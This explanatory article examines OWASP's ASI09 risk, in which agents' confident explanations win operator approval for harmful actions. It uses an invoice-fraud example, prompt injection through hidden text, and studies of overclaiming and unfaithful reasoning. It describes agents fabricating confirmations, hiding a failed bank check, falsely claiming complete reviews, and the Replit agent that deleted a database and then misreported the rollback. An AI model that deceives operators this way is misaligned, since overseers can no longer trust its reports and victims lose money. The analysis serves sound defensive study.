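# Human-agent trust exploitation: how confident explanations from AI agents can win approval for harmful actions

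## Approval steps and what the operator sees

Human-agent trust exploitation means using a person's trust in an AI agent to get them to approve a harmful action. OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, lists it among the main risks of AI agents. Many agents must ask someone for approval before they take a consequential step, such as sending money or deleting files. That person is often busy and may know little about the step beyond what the agent has written. If the agent's account is wrong but convincing, the person may approve a harmful action that the approval step was meant to prevent.

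### Agents, tool calls and the pause

An agent is an AI system that plans and acts through tools such as email, code or payments. Unlike a chatbot that only explains how to pay an invoice, an agent can pay it. According to OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats to these systems, an agent typically works out its own steps towards a goal and keeps some memory of earlier steps.

The language model inside an agent acts on outside systems, such as a bank or mail server, by writing a tool call, which is text that names a tool and gives the values it needs. For a payment, those values might be a payee, an account number and an amount. Ordinary software then reads the call and executes it. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, every tool has a name and a schema for its inputs, and the model can choose and invoke tools by itself. The standard recommends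 but does not require that a person always be able to deny a call.

An approval step goes into the gap between writing the call and executing it. The agent must stop there until the operator, the person who supervises it, allows or refuses the action. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a page of instructions for developers, sets out the mechanism:

1. The developer marks certain tools as needing approval, either always or under a condition. In one example, an email tool asks only when the subject line contains the word "refund".
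2. When the model produces a call to such a tool, the software looks for a decision already on file. If it finds none, it pauses the run and lists the pending call, with the agent's name, the tool's name and the values.
3. The operator approves or rejects the call.
4. The run continues from where it stopped, even if that is much later, because the software can store a paused run in a database.

The operator can also approve a tool for the rest of the run, and the software lets later calls to that tool through without a prompt.

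Products vary a good deal in how they request approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares 15 systems and finds that most request it for one command or call at a time. Some request it once for a whole plan, or show a file change as a comparison of old and new text. The simplest interfaces offer only "allow" and "deny", while others let the operator edit the values before approving.

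Approval steps stop an agent midway because some of its errors are hard or impossible to undo. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a review of finished output misses many such errors, and that nobody can test in advance every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take. For example, Australia's cyber-security agency, ASD (2026), described an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym permitted and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. ASD recommends that a person review and approve what agents do, particularly where other people may be affected.

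Some companies are asking operators to approve actions less often. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in an update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that an automated check would replace action-by-action approval as the default in most of its Claude apps on several plans. Claude Code, its programming agent, returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. If other companies follow, operators will answer fewer requests, and the remaining ones will probably be harder.

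### The action, the record and the explanation

In an invented example, a company uses an agent to process its invoices. The agent asks the operator to approve a payment of €18,400 to a long-standing supplier, into an account the company has never paid. The agent has written under the request: "The invoice matches the purchase order. The supplier has updated its bank details and I have confirmed the new account. Paying today avoids a late fee."

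The action is the payment call, with its payee, account number and amount. The record is the log of which emails and files the agent opened, which tools it used and what those tools returned. The explanation is the agent's account of what it proposes and why. Only the action determines what will happen. If the operator clicks "approve", €18,400 goes to the account number in the call, whether the explanation is true, false or missing.

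Approval screens tend to mix the details of an action with the agent's explanation of it. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a system for building personal agents. Its software sends the operator one request containing the tool's name, the proposed values and a "contextual rationale". A hurried reader may take all of this as a description of the action. Even a short label beside a command, summarising what it does, can be written by the agent.

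Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated checker that reads only the user's messages and the executable part of each tool call. The software strips out everything else, including the agent's prose and its descriptions of its own calls, so that the checker judges "what the agent did, not what the agent said". Anthropic did this because an agent can generate a persuasive argument that the user has already consented. When Anthropic left the agent's messages and the tool results in, the checker did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had authorised. This result is suggestive, though it concerns software and not a person. The longer input was also harder to read, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the agent's wording.

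Looking at the action alone can leave it unclear where the details came from. Anthropic concedes that its checker cannot always determine whether the agent looked up an identifier or made it up. The operator with the invoice has the same problem and needs the record, because the call contains an account number but not its source.

Records of an agent's actions are hard to read, however. *HANSEL* (2026), a study of tools for verifying agents that browse the web, observes that users can verify a summary only by going back to what the agent did, and that full logs bury the relevant steps under failed clicks and abandoned searches. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which reports three user studies, participants missed small but consequential errors when they read a long display of the agent's steps. A display focused on the steps gave useful context but could also give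 people a justification for relying too much on the agent. Because a log looks like proof of work, operators can easily treat its existence as a reason not to read it.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action can be forbidden because of what came before it, so an operator who looks only at the action will find nothing wrong. Suppose the agent had split the job in two. On Monday it replaces the account number in the supplier's file, a change that needs no approval. On Tuesday it asks to pay the supplier €18,400 "to the account on file". Tuesday's request is accurate, but the money still goes to the wrong place. Looking at the action therefore helps only when the request states the action's real destination.

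### What the operator could check, and at what cost

The example adds an AI agent to an old fraud, in which criminals pose as a supplier, announce new bank details and wait for the payment. *Mandate fraud*, from the British police service Report Fraud, describes the scheme without mentioning AI. The FBI's internet crime centre, IC3, puts 2025 losses from business email compromise, the broader category, at $3 billion. Triodos Bank's *Invoice fraud* cites 1,775 reports from businesses in 2021, with an average loss of over £14,000, so the €18,400 in the example is an unremarkable sum. In OWASP's scenario, an attacker plants instructions that make an office assistant replace a vendor's bank details with the attacker's, and the user trusts the assistant and sends the money.

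The operator has several ways to find out. The times below that begin with "perhaps" are rough estimates for a company with orderly books.

- Compare the account number in the request with the one on the last paid invoice. This takes perhaps one minute. It reveals that the account is new, which the agent has already admitted, and does not reveal who changed it.
- Let the bank compare the payee's name with the account number. NOCASH, a payments site, quotes the European Payments Council as saying that this takes no more than five seconds, or less than a tenth of a minute.
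- Open the message from which the agent took the new number. This takes perhaps three minutes. Triodos Bank warns that fraudsters sometimes break into the supplier's real mailbox, so a genuine sender's address proves little.
- Phone the supplier, on a number the company already holds and not one from the message. A fraud manager at Triodos Bank puts this at five minutes.
- Send a small test payment and ask the supplier to confirm its arrival, as Report Fraud advises for large sums. This takes perhaps ten minutes of attention, plus the wait.

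The bank's check is nearly free, but it only compares the payee's name with the account number, which tells the operator less than they need to know. Banks in the euro area have had to offer it since October 2025, and Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) lists the possible results: a match, a close match, no match, or no verification possible. The payer may go ahead after a warning, and the money then goes to the account number entered, whatever name the payer typed. Businesses can opt out of the check for batches of payments. Kirchmann, in *Verification of Payee*, an article for the Euro Banking Association, adds that banks apply different criteria for matching names and that companies trading under several names can produce innocent mismatches. He worries that frequent false alarms will lead clients to ignore future warnings. An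 operator who gets "no match" for a real supplier could therefore dismiss it as a false alarm, and an agent could easily suggest an innocent reason for it.

The phone call is the check that settles the matter, and for this one payment it is plainly worth making. If the operator's time costs the company €40 an hour, a five-minute call costs about €3.30. It pays for itself if more than roughly one such request in 5,500 would otherwise lose the company the whole sum. But an operator who phoned about each of forty requests a day would spend three hours and twenty minutes on the phone. Nobody will do that, so the operator has to pick which requests deserve a call.

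*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) summarises earlier research as finding that people default to accepting an AI's output when checking it takes more effort than it seems to be worth. If the agent writes "I have confirmed the new account", the call to check still takes five minutes, but it seems less worthwhile because the operator has been told that somebody has already checked.

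### Trust, reliance and prompt injection

Automation researchers define trust as an attitude, the operator's expectation that the agent will do the task well and safely. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the agent's output. Trust and reliance don't always go together. An operator who doubts the agent may still approve a payment because the queue is long, and one who thinks highly of it may still phone the supplier because company rules require a call.

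Overreliance means acting on the agent's output when it is wrong and the operator could have discovered the error. Approving the fraudulent payment is overreliance if a five-minute call would have exposed the fraud. If no reasonable check would have exposed it, the operator was unlucky rather than overreliant. One source of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to let an automated recommendation replace one's own search for evidence.

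In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an attachment, so that the agent follows them. In the invoice example, white text on a white background might direct the agent to use the new account and describe it as confirmed. The agent is then compromised, meaning that an attacker has altered its inputs, memory or tools.

The same thing can happen without an attacker targeting the agent. The agent might have believed an ordinary fraudulent email and written "confirmed" because the email sounded definite. In both cases, the operator reads the same three sentences, which are misleading because they make a harmful proposal look sound.

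### The claim in four premises

OWASP's guide says that trust in an agent lowers users' scepticism and increases their reliance on it, and that attackers can use this. It offers this as a description of a threat and not as a measured result. The claim becomes testable once it is in pieces:

1. Agents sometimes describe harmful actions as safe.
2. Operators rely on agents' recommendations instead of checking them.
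3. A fluent, confident explanation increases that reliance even when the explanation is wrong.
4. Operators therefore approve actions they would otherwise refuse.

None of these premises is outlandish, and the second has some early support. In the *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) experiment, 36 people supervised a programming agent, and they were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. But the premises need different evidence, and one can be true while another is false. People might rely heavily on an agent whatever it writes, which would make premise 2 true and premise 3 false.

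Premise 4 is the hardest to establish, because of the word "otherwise". Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic itself says, so the high rate is weak evidence that human oversight is failing. The rate also doesn't show what persuaded users, and someone who clicks "approve" without reading has not been persuaded by an explanation. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do not approve everything. To show that the explanation changes the decision, a researcher would have to give comparable operators the same harmful request with and without the agent's reassuring explanation, and count how many more approve it with the explanation.

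## What OWASP means by human-agent trust exploitation

Human-agent trust exploitation is the ninth entry (ASI09) in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of security risks that OWASP released in December 2025. ASI stands for Agentic Security Initiative, the OWASP group that works on AI agents. OWASP and the companies that explain its list use the term for several different things, only some of which involve a misleading explanation.

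### How OWASP made the list

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, became known for its Top 10 list of security flaws in web applications. Its GenAI Security Project later wrote a similar list for applications built on large language models. OWASP (2026) reported that the GenAI project had more than 30,000 members in September 2026.

The list for agents took more than a year to produce. In its press release, OWASP (2025) credits over 100 security researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology companies. A review board with members from bodies such as the US standards institute NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute then evaluated the draft. OWASP (2025) describes the list as "globally peer-reviewed" on its web page.

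Peer review here means that experts commented on drafts, by the thousand according to the list's leaders. This is a good way to collect threats that practitioners worry about and to catch badly described ones, but it cannot measure how often an operator believes a false explanation. Many of the contributors also sell protection against the risks on the list. In the press release, a company called HUMAN endorses the list and then recommends its own product for governing agents. None of this makes the list wrong, but a risk's inclusion shows only that many informed people consider it important, not that it is common.

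### What the entry covers

In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a launch post summarising all ten entries, project leaders Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario describe ASI09 in one sentence: "Confident, polished explanations misled human operators into approving harmful actions". They attribute the operators' error to the explanations, use the past tense to report something that has happened, and mention no attacker.

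Other summaries are broader. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* defines ASI09 as abuse of trust and of authority bias, the tendency to defer to apparent experts. The abuse may be meant to get the user to approve something unsafe or to reveal sensitive information, which involves no approval.

PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09*, a security company's guide to the entry, breaks it into patterns. Four of them look like this when applied to the invoice agent:

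- Insufficient explainability: the operator cannot question the agent's reasoning because there is too little of it. The agent asks for the payment and gives only an invoice number.
- Missing confirmation: one prompt leads directly to an irreversible step. The operator types "deal with today's invoices" and the agent pays them all.
- Emotional manipulation: human-seeming cues push the operator towards something unsafe. The agent writes that it would hate to see the operator blamed for a late fee.
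- Fake explainability: the agent makes up plausible reasons. It writes "I have confirmed the new account" when it has confirmed nothing.

These failures are quite different. An operator is badly placed whether the agent gives no reasons or invents them, but the obvious remedy for a silent agent is to make it explain itself, which gives it more chances to make things up. When an agent acts without asking for confirmation, there is no request whose wording could matter. Only emotional manipulation and fake explainability clearly fit the sentence in the launch post.

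*OWASP ASI09 Explained*, by the software auditing firm Zealynx, divides the subject differently, with headings that include authority bias and anthropomorphism, the habit of treating a personable machine as if it were a person. It also observes that ASI09 is the only entry in which the target is the user's reasoning about what to approve, rather than the agent's code or context. This is probably the best short explanation of why the entry exists. An attacker who wants a harmful payment to go through has to get past both the agent and the operator, and the other nine entries mostly concern the agent.

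The NHI Management Group, which publishes guidance on software identities and permissions, notes that vendors variously describe the risk as user manipulation, over-reliance, automation bias or consent bypass. The group itself describes it as an agent influencing a person to authorise an action they would otherwise question. This is close to the launch post's sentence and matches the term's narrow sense in the four premises, where an operator approves a harmful action because of a misleading explanation.

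### Where the entry came from

OWASP's guide to agentic threats had already described two threats to the human side of an agent system among its seventeen: Human Manipulation and Overwhelming Human in the Loop.

Human Manipulation is the clear precursor to ASI09. OWASP illustrates Human Manipulation with the invoice fraud and with a phishing attack, in which a compromised assistant tells the user to install a security update and links to a site that steals the user's account. In both scenarios, the assistant supplies a bank account or a link, and the user performs the harmful step by sending the money or clicking. In the launch post, the agent performs the harmful step and the operator only permits it. This difference matters when designing a defence, because software can hold an agent's payment until somebody has checked it, but a user who believes a false account number may type it into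 a banking website that the agent does not use.

Some accounts of ASI09 keep the older picture. PointGuard AI describes the agent as manipulating a human into performing "the final, audited action".

Overwhelming Human in the Loop covers attacks on the operator's capacity to review. OWASP gives three scenarios:

- An attacker tampers with the interface, hiding critical information or inventing a false context for the decision.
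- An attacker floods reviewers with tasks and artificial deadlines until they approve in a hurry.
- An attacker introduces inconsistencies that gradually make people trust the system less, so that they no longer know which decisions to believe.

Tampering with the interface resembles a misleading explanation and would fit easily under ASI09. With flooding, an operator who has two hundred pending requests may approve a fraudulent one without reading any of the agent's account, so a more honest account would not have helped. The attack on trust does not fit under ASI09, which is about exploiting trust, because its harm comes from too little trust. If the invoice agent has raised thirty false alarms this month, the operator may well dismiss the thirty-first, even though it is correct.

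Judging by the launch post's wording, ASI09 therefore seems to be Human Manipulation narrowed to approvals, with overload left out. The guide gives this inference some support, because the version OWASP updated in December 2025 to match the new list still treats manipulation and overload as separate threats.

### Four test cases

ASI09 concerns why the operator let a harmful action through, while its neighbouring categories concern the agent's behaviour. In goal hijack (ASI01), an attacker redirects what the agent is trying to do. A rogue agent (ASI10), according to Microsoft, has drifted or been compromised so that it does harm beyond its intended scope. Misinformation, an entry in OWASP's separate list for language models, is also about what the model produces. An incident can therefore fall under both ASI09 and one of these other categories.

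| What happens to the invoice | Why the agent chose the account | What the operator does | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text tells the agent to use a new account. The agent may pay without asking, and does. | An attacker's instruction | Nothing, since nobody asks | Goal hijack |
| The agent looks up another supplier with a similar name and reports that the account matches. | An honest mistake | Believes it and approves | Misinformation, plus ASI09 if no exploiter is needed |
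| Hidden text tells the agent to use a new account and to describe it as confirmed. | An attacker's instruction | Believes it and approves | Goal hijack and ASI09 |
| Nobody interferes. The agent, told to clear the queue by evening, skips the check and writes that it phoned the supplier. | Its own pursuit of the task | Believes it and approves | Rogue agent and ASI09 |

OWASP can give one event several labels. In early 2026 it catalogued a breach of Mexican government agencies by attackers who used Anthropic's Claude. According to Claw Times, a small news site, OWASP assigned the breach two entries from its language-model list and the tool misuse entry from its agent list.

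The hijacked agent that pays without asking is the easiest case, though PointGuard AI's "missing confirmation" pattern would arguably bring it under ASI09 as well. That reading has some merit, since somebody trusted the agent enough to let it pay unsupervised. But they gave it that trust when they set it up, and the attack did nothing to influence them. If every excessive permission counted as exploited trust, ASI09 would cover most of OWASP's list.

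The central case, in which a hijacked agent persuades the operator, needs more than one label. If the company investigates and records only a goal hijack, it will look for ways to keep hidden text away from the agent. That is sensible, but the operator will remain just as ready to believe the next false "confirmed", whatever its source.

An agent that deceives on its own initiative is harder to classify because OWASP's definitions are inconsistent. The summary of threats in OWASP's guide says misaligned and deceptive behaviour arises "without direct malicious input", but the longer description of the same threat a few pages later begins with attackers who exploit prompt injection. The boundary between ASI01 and ASI10 is also unclear. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* counts compromised agents as rogue, and a hijacked agent is certainly compromised. In the table,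 the dividing line is whether someone else supplied the harmful goal. That seems the most useful place for it, but other people could reasonably draw it elsewhere.

Deception by an agent is also not enough for ASI09. In one of the guide's examples, an agent hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep software out, by falsely claiming to have a vision impairment. OWASP lists this under deceptive behaviour, not Human Manipulation. The person was a stranger doing a small job, who wasn't responsible for supervising the agent and couldn't stop it. An operator is supposed to catch harmful actions before approving them, and fails to do so when they believe the agent's lie.

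The honest agent that looks up the wrong supplier falls between misinformation and ASI09. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, which reports on the 2026 edition of the language-model list, mentions poor human decision-making as one consequence of misinformation, so the older category already includes effects on the operator's decisions. Agents make the problem worse through what OWASP calls a cascading hallucination, in which a false statement enters an agent's memory and that agent or others later rely on it. After one mistaken approval, next month's request might cite an "account confirmed in June". An operator who checked the record would find an entry saying so and would still be wrong.

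### Whether exploitation needs an exploiter

Whether an honest mistake belongs under ASI09 depends on what "exploitation" means, and published accounts disagree about that. Palo Alto Networks writes that attackers exploit the user's excessive trust. SecureFlag's *Human-Agent Trust Exploitation Vulnerability in LLM* attributes the exploitation to "attackers or unsafe designs", and a training course by Snyk, another security company, attributes it to attackers or faulty agents.

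Velida's *Preventing Human-Agent Trust Exploitation in AI Agents* uses the broadest definition. Velida is a software developer who built a health-data agent as a side project, and he says ASI09 differs from most of the other risks because no outsider has to be involved. In his example, the agent reports that the user's sleep improved by 23% in a month, perhaps because one of its tools failed and it filled the gap with a plausible number. The reassured user then changes the timing of a medication or skips a doctor's appointment. Under the narrow definition, this would be misinformation that somebody acted on, since the agent proposed nothing for approval, but the psychology and the damage are the same.

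OWASP's guide describes trust exploitation both with and without an attacker. Its definition of Human Manipulation involves attackers who coerce an agent into manipulating its users, but its introduction refers to "agents exploiting the trust humans develop" without mentioning an attacker.

There is a decent argument that ASI09 should require an exploiter. Without that requirement, it covers every case in which someone approves something harmful because they relied on an agent's wrong answer. Psychologists and engineers have studied that for decades as overreliance, and a security list adds little by renaming it. Security work also usually starts from an adversary, because defenders need to know what the adversary wants and can do.

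The argument for counting both attacks and agent mistakes is stronger, at least for judging whether approval steps work. The operator reads the same misleading explanation whether a criminal planted it or the agent made a mistake, and the company cannot tell in advance which it will face. It makes sense to record the cause separately.

However, an attacker can target the operator's weak points, which can make a fraudulent payment harder to catch than the agent's own mistake. If the agent mixes up two suppliers, the names may differ visibly, or the bank's name check may return "no match". A criminal who knows that the operator relies on this check can open an account in a name that passes it, and can write the hidden text so that the agent mentions the successful check.

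The other difference is that attackers can try repeatedly, which raises their chance of succeeding at least once. As an invented example, suppose operators refuse 90% of fraudulent requests that come with a good story. If a criminal sends the same poisoned invoice to ten companies and their operators decide independently, the chance that at least one company pays is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Experiments in which people overlook an AI system's accidental errors are therefore relevant to ASI09, but they may understate what a deliberate attack would achieve.

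### Whether it has happened

After listing the ten entries, Sotiropoulos and colleagues write, "These are not theoretical risks." They name an incident or a demonstrated attack for six of them. For example, they cite EchoLeak for goal hijack, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data, and for rogue agents they cite a coding agent at the software company Replit that deleted a database. They give no example for ASI09, nor for identity and privilege abuse, insecure communication between agents, or cascading failures.

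The lack of an example in the launch post doesn't show that the risk is theoretical. Privilege abuse would be a real threat even if a launch post gave no example of it, because attackers have used stolen credentials for as long as there have been passwords. The post was introducing a list and may not have had space for an example. Still, "misled human operators into approving harmful actions" is a claim about past events, and the post gives readers nothing they can look up to check it.

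OWASP has since published much more about incidents, in version 2.01 of its report on the state of agentic security, released in June 2026. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes the 2025 edition as a catalogue of plausible threats and the new one as a catalogue of software vulnerabilities, vendors' warnings and breach reports "tied to nearly every category of agentic risk". The article does not identify the exceptions. The incidents it describes involve poisoned software packages, flaws in coding tools and an agent that ignored its instructions. None of them resulted from an operator approving something because the agent's reasons were convincing.

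OWASP's round-up for the first quarter of 2026, which OWASP warns is not exhaustive, contains eight incidents. Claw Times summarises each in a line or two. They include an agent that deleted the contents of an inbox, a data leak through an internal agent at Meta, and attacks on the software supply chain. In those summaries, excessive permissions, faulty configuration and injected instructions cause the damage. Claw Times also reports, as one of the patterns OWASP found across the quarter, that human trust in AI outputs "remains a critical weakness". The eight incidents as summarised don't demonstrate this, though it may well be right.

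The 2026 edition of the language-model list does not obviously fill the gap either. SC Media's report says in general terms that misinformation can lead to bad decisions, but it gives no specific case.

*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a separate, larger public index, matches each of its more than 7,000 entries to OWASP's categories. It is a good place to search for candidate cases, but an ASI09 label would only show how somebody classified an event. Each case would still need evidence that an operator read the agent's explanation and believed it.

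That evidence is often missing because, as PointGuard AI points out, the human performs the last recorded step, so the agent's part can be invisible to investigators. If the invoice payment turns out to be fraudulent, the company's log may show the amount, the account number and the name of the employee who clicked "approve". Unless the software also saved the three sentences the employee read, the case will look like an ordinary payment error, and the company will file it as one. Such incidents could therefore be fairly common and still rarely appear in any catalogue. The same difficulty makes the claim hard to refute, so the absence of cases should not count in its favour. To find out whether this is happening to it, a company needs to store the explanation exactly as it appeared on the screen, along with the operator's decision and how long the operator took to make it.

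## How agents come to give misleading explanations

Premise 1 claims only that agents sometimes describe harmful actions as safe, whatever the cause. A company that wants to prevent this needs to know the cause, however. Take the sentence "I have confirmed the new account" from the invoice example. It could have come about in four ways:

- An attacker altered what the agent read. Hidden text in the invoice told the agent to call the account confirmed, and the record contains that text.
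- The agent was sincerely wrong. It compared the new number with a supplier file that already held the fraudster's number. The record shows a real check against a bad source.
- Training had rewarded answers that people approve of. Reassuring lines about checks had earned high ratings, so the agent wrote one. The record shows no check.
- The agent concealed what it was doing. It ran the bank's name check, got "no match" and left the result out, because the operator might have stopped the payment. The record contains a result that the explanation omits.

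"Sincerely" means only that the information available to the agent supported what it wrote, whether or not language models have beliefs. The causes also overlap. Training can make an agent more likely to repeat an attacker's lie in a confident tone or to fill a gap with a plausible guess.

### Attacks on what the agent reads

Prompt injection works because instructions and data both reach an agent's language model as text, and the model can't always tell them apart. An attacker may therefore be able to change both the agent's action and its explanation. The explanation then matches the action, so an operator who looks for inconsistencies between them will find none. An attacker who can forge the approval dialog doesn't need the agent to give a misleading explanation.

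The clearest recorded case of someone following harmful advice from an apparent AI assistant involved no agent, although researchers have tested people with compromised agents in experiments. Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* describes an infection that the security company investigated in December 2025. A Mac owner searched Google for a way to clear disk space and found, among the top results, a shared ChatGPT conversation on OpenAI's own site. An attacker had created the conversation and manipulated the search results to promote it. It contained polite, numbered instructions and assurances that they were safe and would not touch personal data. The owner followed them, and malware stole the owner's password and took control of the machine. Huntress also found near-identical conversations on Grok, a rival chatbot.

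The victim was persuaded, at least in the sense that they read the instructions and carried them out, but it is harder to know what persuaded them. Huntress lists several things the victim trusted, including the search engine, the website's address and the familiar look of a chat. A forum post at the top of the same results might have worked just as well. The victim also performed the harmful action personally, like the user in OWASP's phishing scenario, so there was no approval step.

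### Errors without an attacker

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, would not work, according to Fortune (2025). In Lemkin's posts, which the news site LatestLY reproduces, the agent claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

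Accounts differ on whether the agent persuaded him. The Stack, a technology news site, wrote that he "certainly seemed to believe" the claim. Vanlightly, who blogs about software, wrote that he went against the agent's advice. Both could be right if he believed the claim for a while and then tried anyway. In that case, the false claim delayed him a little and worried him a good deal. It played no part in the deletion, which nobody had approved. The claim is also an odd fit for ASI09, because it made a useful step look pointless rather than a harmful one look safe.

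It is unclear why the agent made the claim. According to Fortune, Lemkin thought it had either made the answer up or not known about the recovery options. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that included database changes. But that passage refers to the user's development environment, and the agent had deleted the live database. An agent relying on the documentation could therefore have concluded in good faith that the feature did not apply. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode. These changes limit what a mistaken agent can destroy but do little to make its statements more accurate.

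Coding agents make false reports in more routine work too. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) starts from cases in which a user challenged a claim in an agent's report and the agent admitted that the claim was inaccurate or unsupported. In one example, a user complained about missing database tables. The agent reported that it had fixed the setup, but its new code discarded every database command it was meant to run. These cases show that false reports happen, but not how often, because the method finds only those that a user noticed. It may also include a few true claims, since chatbots sometimes back down just because a user objects.

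*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) measures how often agents give misleading reports of their work. Agents were given review tasks in which they had to read a set of files and find planted defects. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file entirely unread. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of those incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files. These figures imply that at least 40% of all runs ended in a misleading report (0.679 × 0.59 ≈ 0.40). Agents also missed planted defects more often in runs with misleading reports than in runs where they read at least part of every required file.

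This is the most direct support for premise 1. The tasks were artificial, so the rate may well be lower in everyday work, and failing to mention an unread file is less serious than falsely claiming to have read everything. Still, an operator would approve a software release based on a statement like "I have reviewed all the files."

When an agent claimed to have done a complete review, its context (the text available to the model as it wrote) contradicted the claim, so it would be generous to call these agents sincerely wrong. But the contradiction doesn't establish that they intended to deceive. The model may just have written what a finished review usually sounds like.

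### Why an explanation need not be faithful

A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes everything else, by producing a likely continuation of the text so far. That text already contains the proposed action, so a plausible reason for the action is likely to come next. The reason may be faithful, meaning that it states what actually produced the proposal, but nothing in how the model generates text guarantees this. People naturally assume that an agent can give a faithful explanation, because a person who is asked "why did you do that?" seems to have some access to the answer.

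*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which leave out something that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite something that did not. In its example, a model compares a 54-year-old man who is intelligent and compassionate with a 26-year-old woman who enjoys helping people and solves problems well, and gives the woman a 74% chance of being more qualified for a nursing job. If the model explains only that she enjoys helping people, the explanation is incomplete if her age or sex also influenced the answer, and unsound if that trait did not.

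Incomplete explanations are the worse problem for an operator, because every statement in them can be true. Suppose the invoice agent writes that paying today avoids a late fee but doesn't mention that it got the account number from hidden text. The operator can check the late fee and find that it is real.

To measure how often explanations are incomplete, researchers need to know what influenced the answer, and the easiest way is to plant the influence themselves. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, each with a hint towards a wrong answer. In one hint, a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and in another, it came from an answer key obtained without authorisation. Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before the answer that the user sees, so Young could search both texts for a mention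 of the hint.

Models gave the wrong answer the hint pointed to in 10,506 cases. In 55.4% of these, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the visible answer did not, and in another 11.8%, neither mentioned it. Someone reading only the answers would therefore have found no sign of the hint in about two-thirds of the cases. The share in which only the reasoning mentioned the hint varied widely by model, from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. None of the 819 answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint.

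These rates probably overstate how much an agent would leave out if an operator asked for its reasons. Young's prompt asked the models to select one answer, not to list what had influenced them, so a terse reply counts as an omission. Young also searched for keywords such as "professor" and "leaked", which can miss a paraphrase. Even careful readings of the same text can produce different rates. In *Lie to Me*, a companion study on the same models, Young (2026) used two automated methods to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint, and they gave acknowledgment rates of 69.7% and 82.6%.

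Only some of the results fit the idea that models hide whatever would look bad. When the hint was the professor's opinion, models mentioned it in both the reasoning and the answer 58.8% of the time. When it was the illicit answer key, they mentioned it only in the reasoning 62.7% of the time. But the hint they most often left out of the answer, at 72.2%, was that they had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation, which is not disreputable. Young suggests that training on correct answers alone may have taught models to leave out hints that would look suspicious. That explanation seems incomplete, because a reward for correctness does not depend on how the answer looks.

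Models can give misleading explanations even without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' reasoning on ordinary test questions. For instance, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, giving a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be the real source of the answer. Models that reason at length were more faithful in this study, but not entirely so.

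Explanations still carry useful information, which an operator would lose by ignoring them altogether. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) asked models to predict how other models would behave, and found that seeing those models' explanations helped on average. But about 7% of explanations from leading models, and about 15% from two small models, were so misleading that every predictor got the answer wrong. If the 7% rate held for approval requests, an operator who reviewed forty a day would see nearly three such explanations, and couldn't identify them from the wording.

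An agent may also misreport its own work without an attacker or a motive to deceive. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 real sessions with coding agents and found that a report referred to about one action in eleven. Much of this omission is harmless, since a summary that mentioned every action would just be the log. More worryingly, as an agent's work departed from its original plan, its report increasingly resembled the plan rather than the work. An invoice agent that planned to phone the supplier but skipped the call could therefore report having made it. Reports covered about as much of the work in sessions that later needed human correction as in other sessions, so a thin report was not a warning sign.

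### Training that rewards looking right

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) recounts an example of how training guided by people's judgements can go wrong. In 2017, researchers trained a robot hand to grasp a ball by having people rate videos of its attempts. Sometimes the hand was merely between the camera and the ball, but the raters thought it had succeeded. The training therefore rewarded the hand for appearing to grasp the ball.

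Developers train language models in a similar way, with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first compare or rate a model's answers. The developers then train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those judgments, and adjust the original model so that its answers score higher. The reward model learns what people approve of, which is usually but not always close to what is correct.

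Suppose people approve 90% of correct answers, 40% of clumsy wrong ones and 65% of well-argued wrong ones. A model does best by being right when it can, but when it can't answer a question, it can still raise its chance of approval from 40% to 65% by arguing better. The incentive to mislead is therefore strongest on questions the model can't answer, which is also where people most need a warning.

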